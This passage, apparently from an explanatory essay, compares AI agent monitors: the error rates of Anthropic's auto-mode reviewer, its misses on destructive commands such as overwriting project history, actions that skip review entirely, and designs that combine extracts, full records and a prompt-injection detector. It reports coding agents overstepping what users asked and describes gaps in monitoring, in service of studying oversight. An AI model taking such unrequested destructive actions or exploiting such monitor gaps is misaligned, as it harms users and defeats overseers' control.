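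The two companies' monitors do different jobs. Anthropic's reviewer has to decide within moments whether to let one command run, and it looks for a known list of dangers. It makes sense for a monitor that reviews finished sessions to read more, because it has more time and looks for any sign that something went wrong, including problems no one has listed.

### What the published error rates show

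Anthropic published error rates for the reviewer in auto mode. The reviewer first runs a fast check on each action, with instructions to "err on the side of blocking". If the check flags an action, the same model reviews it again, this time reasoning before it decides.

| | Harmless actions blocked, in real use | Real overreaching actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
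| Fast check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Number of cases | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |

Both steps read the same material apart from a final instruction, so the table measures the effect of caution and effort, not information. It also shows why a single score can mislead. On the measure used by Guan and colleagues, calculated from the first two columns, the fast check alone scores 0.934 × 0.915 = 0.85 and the two steps together score 0.83 × 0.996 = 0.83. But in 10,000 harmless actions, the fast check would block 850 and the two steps together only 40. Most users would choose the two steps, because harmless actions are far more common than dangerous ones.

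The 17% figure comes from 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found those cases because an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing from the sample, and the reviewer may do worse on them.

The 17% miss rate does not show whether the filter helped. Showing that would require the same reviewer's miss rate on the same actions with the full record, at the same rate of false alarms. Anthropic does report why the reviewer failed. In most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The filter had kept both the request and the command. Because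 the reviewer misjudged evidence it already had, sending more of the record would not obviously have prevented these failures.

Another test compared the reviewer with people. Anthropic reports that 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command during a coding session, and 13.6% of them refused it. The reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and approved 6 that testers had refused. This is good evidence that the reviewer catches more dangerous commands than people who are clicking through requests. But the test did not compare two inputs to the reviewer, and it could not measure false alarms because every test command was dangerous. The testers were also not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful.

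Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, possibly based on how risky their work was, and the comparison excludes sessions that were not flagged.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. This figure is not directly comparable to Anthropic's 17%, because the testers chose cases where the right answer was unclear. Many of the missed actions never reached the reviewer, because auto mode allows the agent to edit files inside the user's project without review. Choosing which actions to review is therefore also a filter, and a stronger reviewer cannot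 catch the actions it leaves out.

OpenAI's early figures don't show what share of all problems its monitor caught. The monitor flagged everything that employees had independently reported, along with other problems, but employees report only what they notice.

### Saving everything, reading a selection

The case for full records is strongest for problems that nobody has foreseen. The essay *Blessed information, garbage information, cursed information* and the discussion below it illustrate the disagreement with server logs, which are automatic records of what a computer has done. An engineer explaining one customer's slow service may face 50,000 useless lines for every useful one. A statistical method that removes nine tenths of the useless lines still leaves 5,000. Knowing the minute when the trouble occurred cuts a week's 50,000 useless lines to about five, because a week has about 10,000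 minutes. The essay concludes that an engineer needs information selected for the particular problem.

One reader objected that nobody can make this selection before the problem occurs. Any filter designed in advance relies on how the system normally behaves, and a fault is a departure from normal behaviour. An engineer may leave a variable out of the log because they expect it never to change, and then it does. The reader advised saving almost everything. The essay's author replied that the entries a compression method fits worst could point to faults, but admitted that logs contain many harmless oddities.

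The essay and the objection can both be right, because the essay is about what a monitor should read and the objection is about what to keep. The filter that picks out one minute works only after a customer has complained, and only if someone saved that minute. Storing a record also costs much less than having a capable model read it. Filtering helps because reading is expensive and extra material distracts the monitor, but neither is a reason to delete records.

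AI developers have faced the same difficulty. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures appear only when a model is put to the full range of real uses, and proposes finding them from how users respond. The evidence may then be a user's complaint several messages later, which a filter designed to extract suspicious commands would drop. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that emerged when staff used a model built for long tasks, and that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. An investigator can build such tests only from a record that includes more than the old tests looked for.

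Later audits also need the full record, because without it no one can find out what the filter dropped, and k can only be guessed. OpenAI's account of its monitoring lists tests on recorded incidents and audits of current traffic among its evaluation methods, and both need something to compare the monitor's verdicts with.

Several designs keep a monitor's input short without discarding the rest of the record. One divides the record between separate systems. In auto mode, a separate detector scans the files and web pages that the reviewer never sees, and warns the agent if they seem to contain planted instructions. Together, the reviewer and detector cover everything in the record except the agent's own words. Anthropic regards monitoring the agent's reasoning as a complement to this arrangement, since a harmful plan may appear in the reasoning before any single action looks wrong.

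A monitor can also read an extract first and ask for the full record if it has doubts. This saves effort, but it fails when the filter has removed every sign of a problem, because the monitor then has no reason to ask. The monitor must therefore read some full records regardless of what the extract contains, for example for a random sample of sessions or before any action that cannot be undone.

Marking the relevant passages in a full record avoids that trap, and highlighting worked well for people reading causal diagrams. It may help a language model less, because the record stays just as long and still contains the distracting text. A monitor could also follow the procedure that worked for GPT-4 as a judge. It would first decide from the request and the commands what the agent should have done, write that down, and only then read the agent's explanation.

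Finally, two monitors can check the same session, one reading extracts and the other reading the full record. Suppose the first catches 72% of problems, the second catches 78%, and either can raise the alarm. If their misses are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.28 × 0.22, or 94%. If the full-record monitor catches everything the other one does, the pair still catches only 78% and costs more to run. If each monitor raises false alarms 1% of the time and these rarely coincide, the pair raises them almost 2% of the time. Two copies of one model are likely to miss many of the same problems, so the second monitor adds more if it uses a different model as well as a different input.
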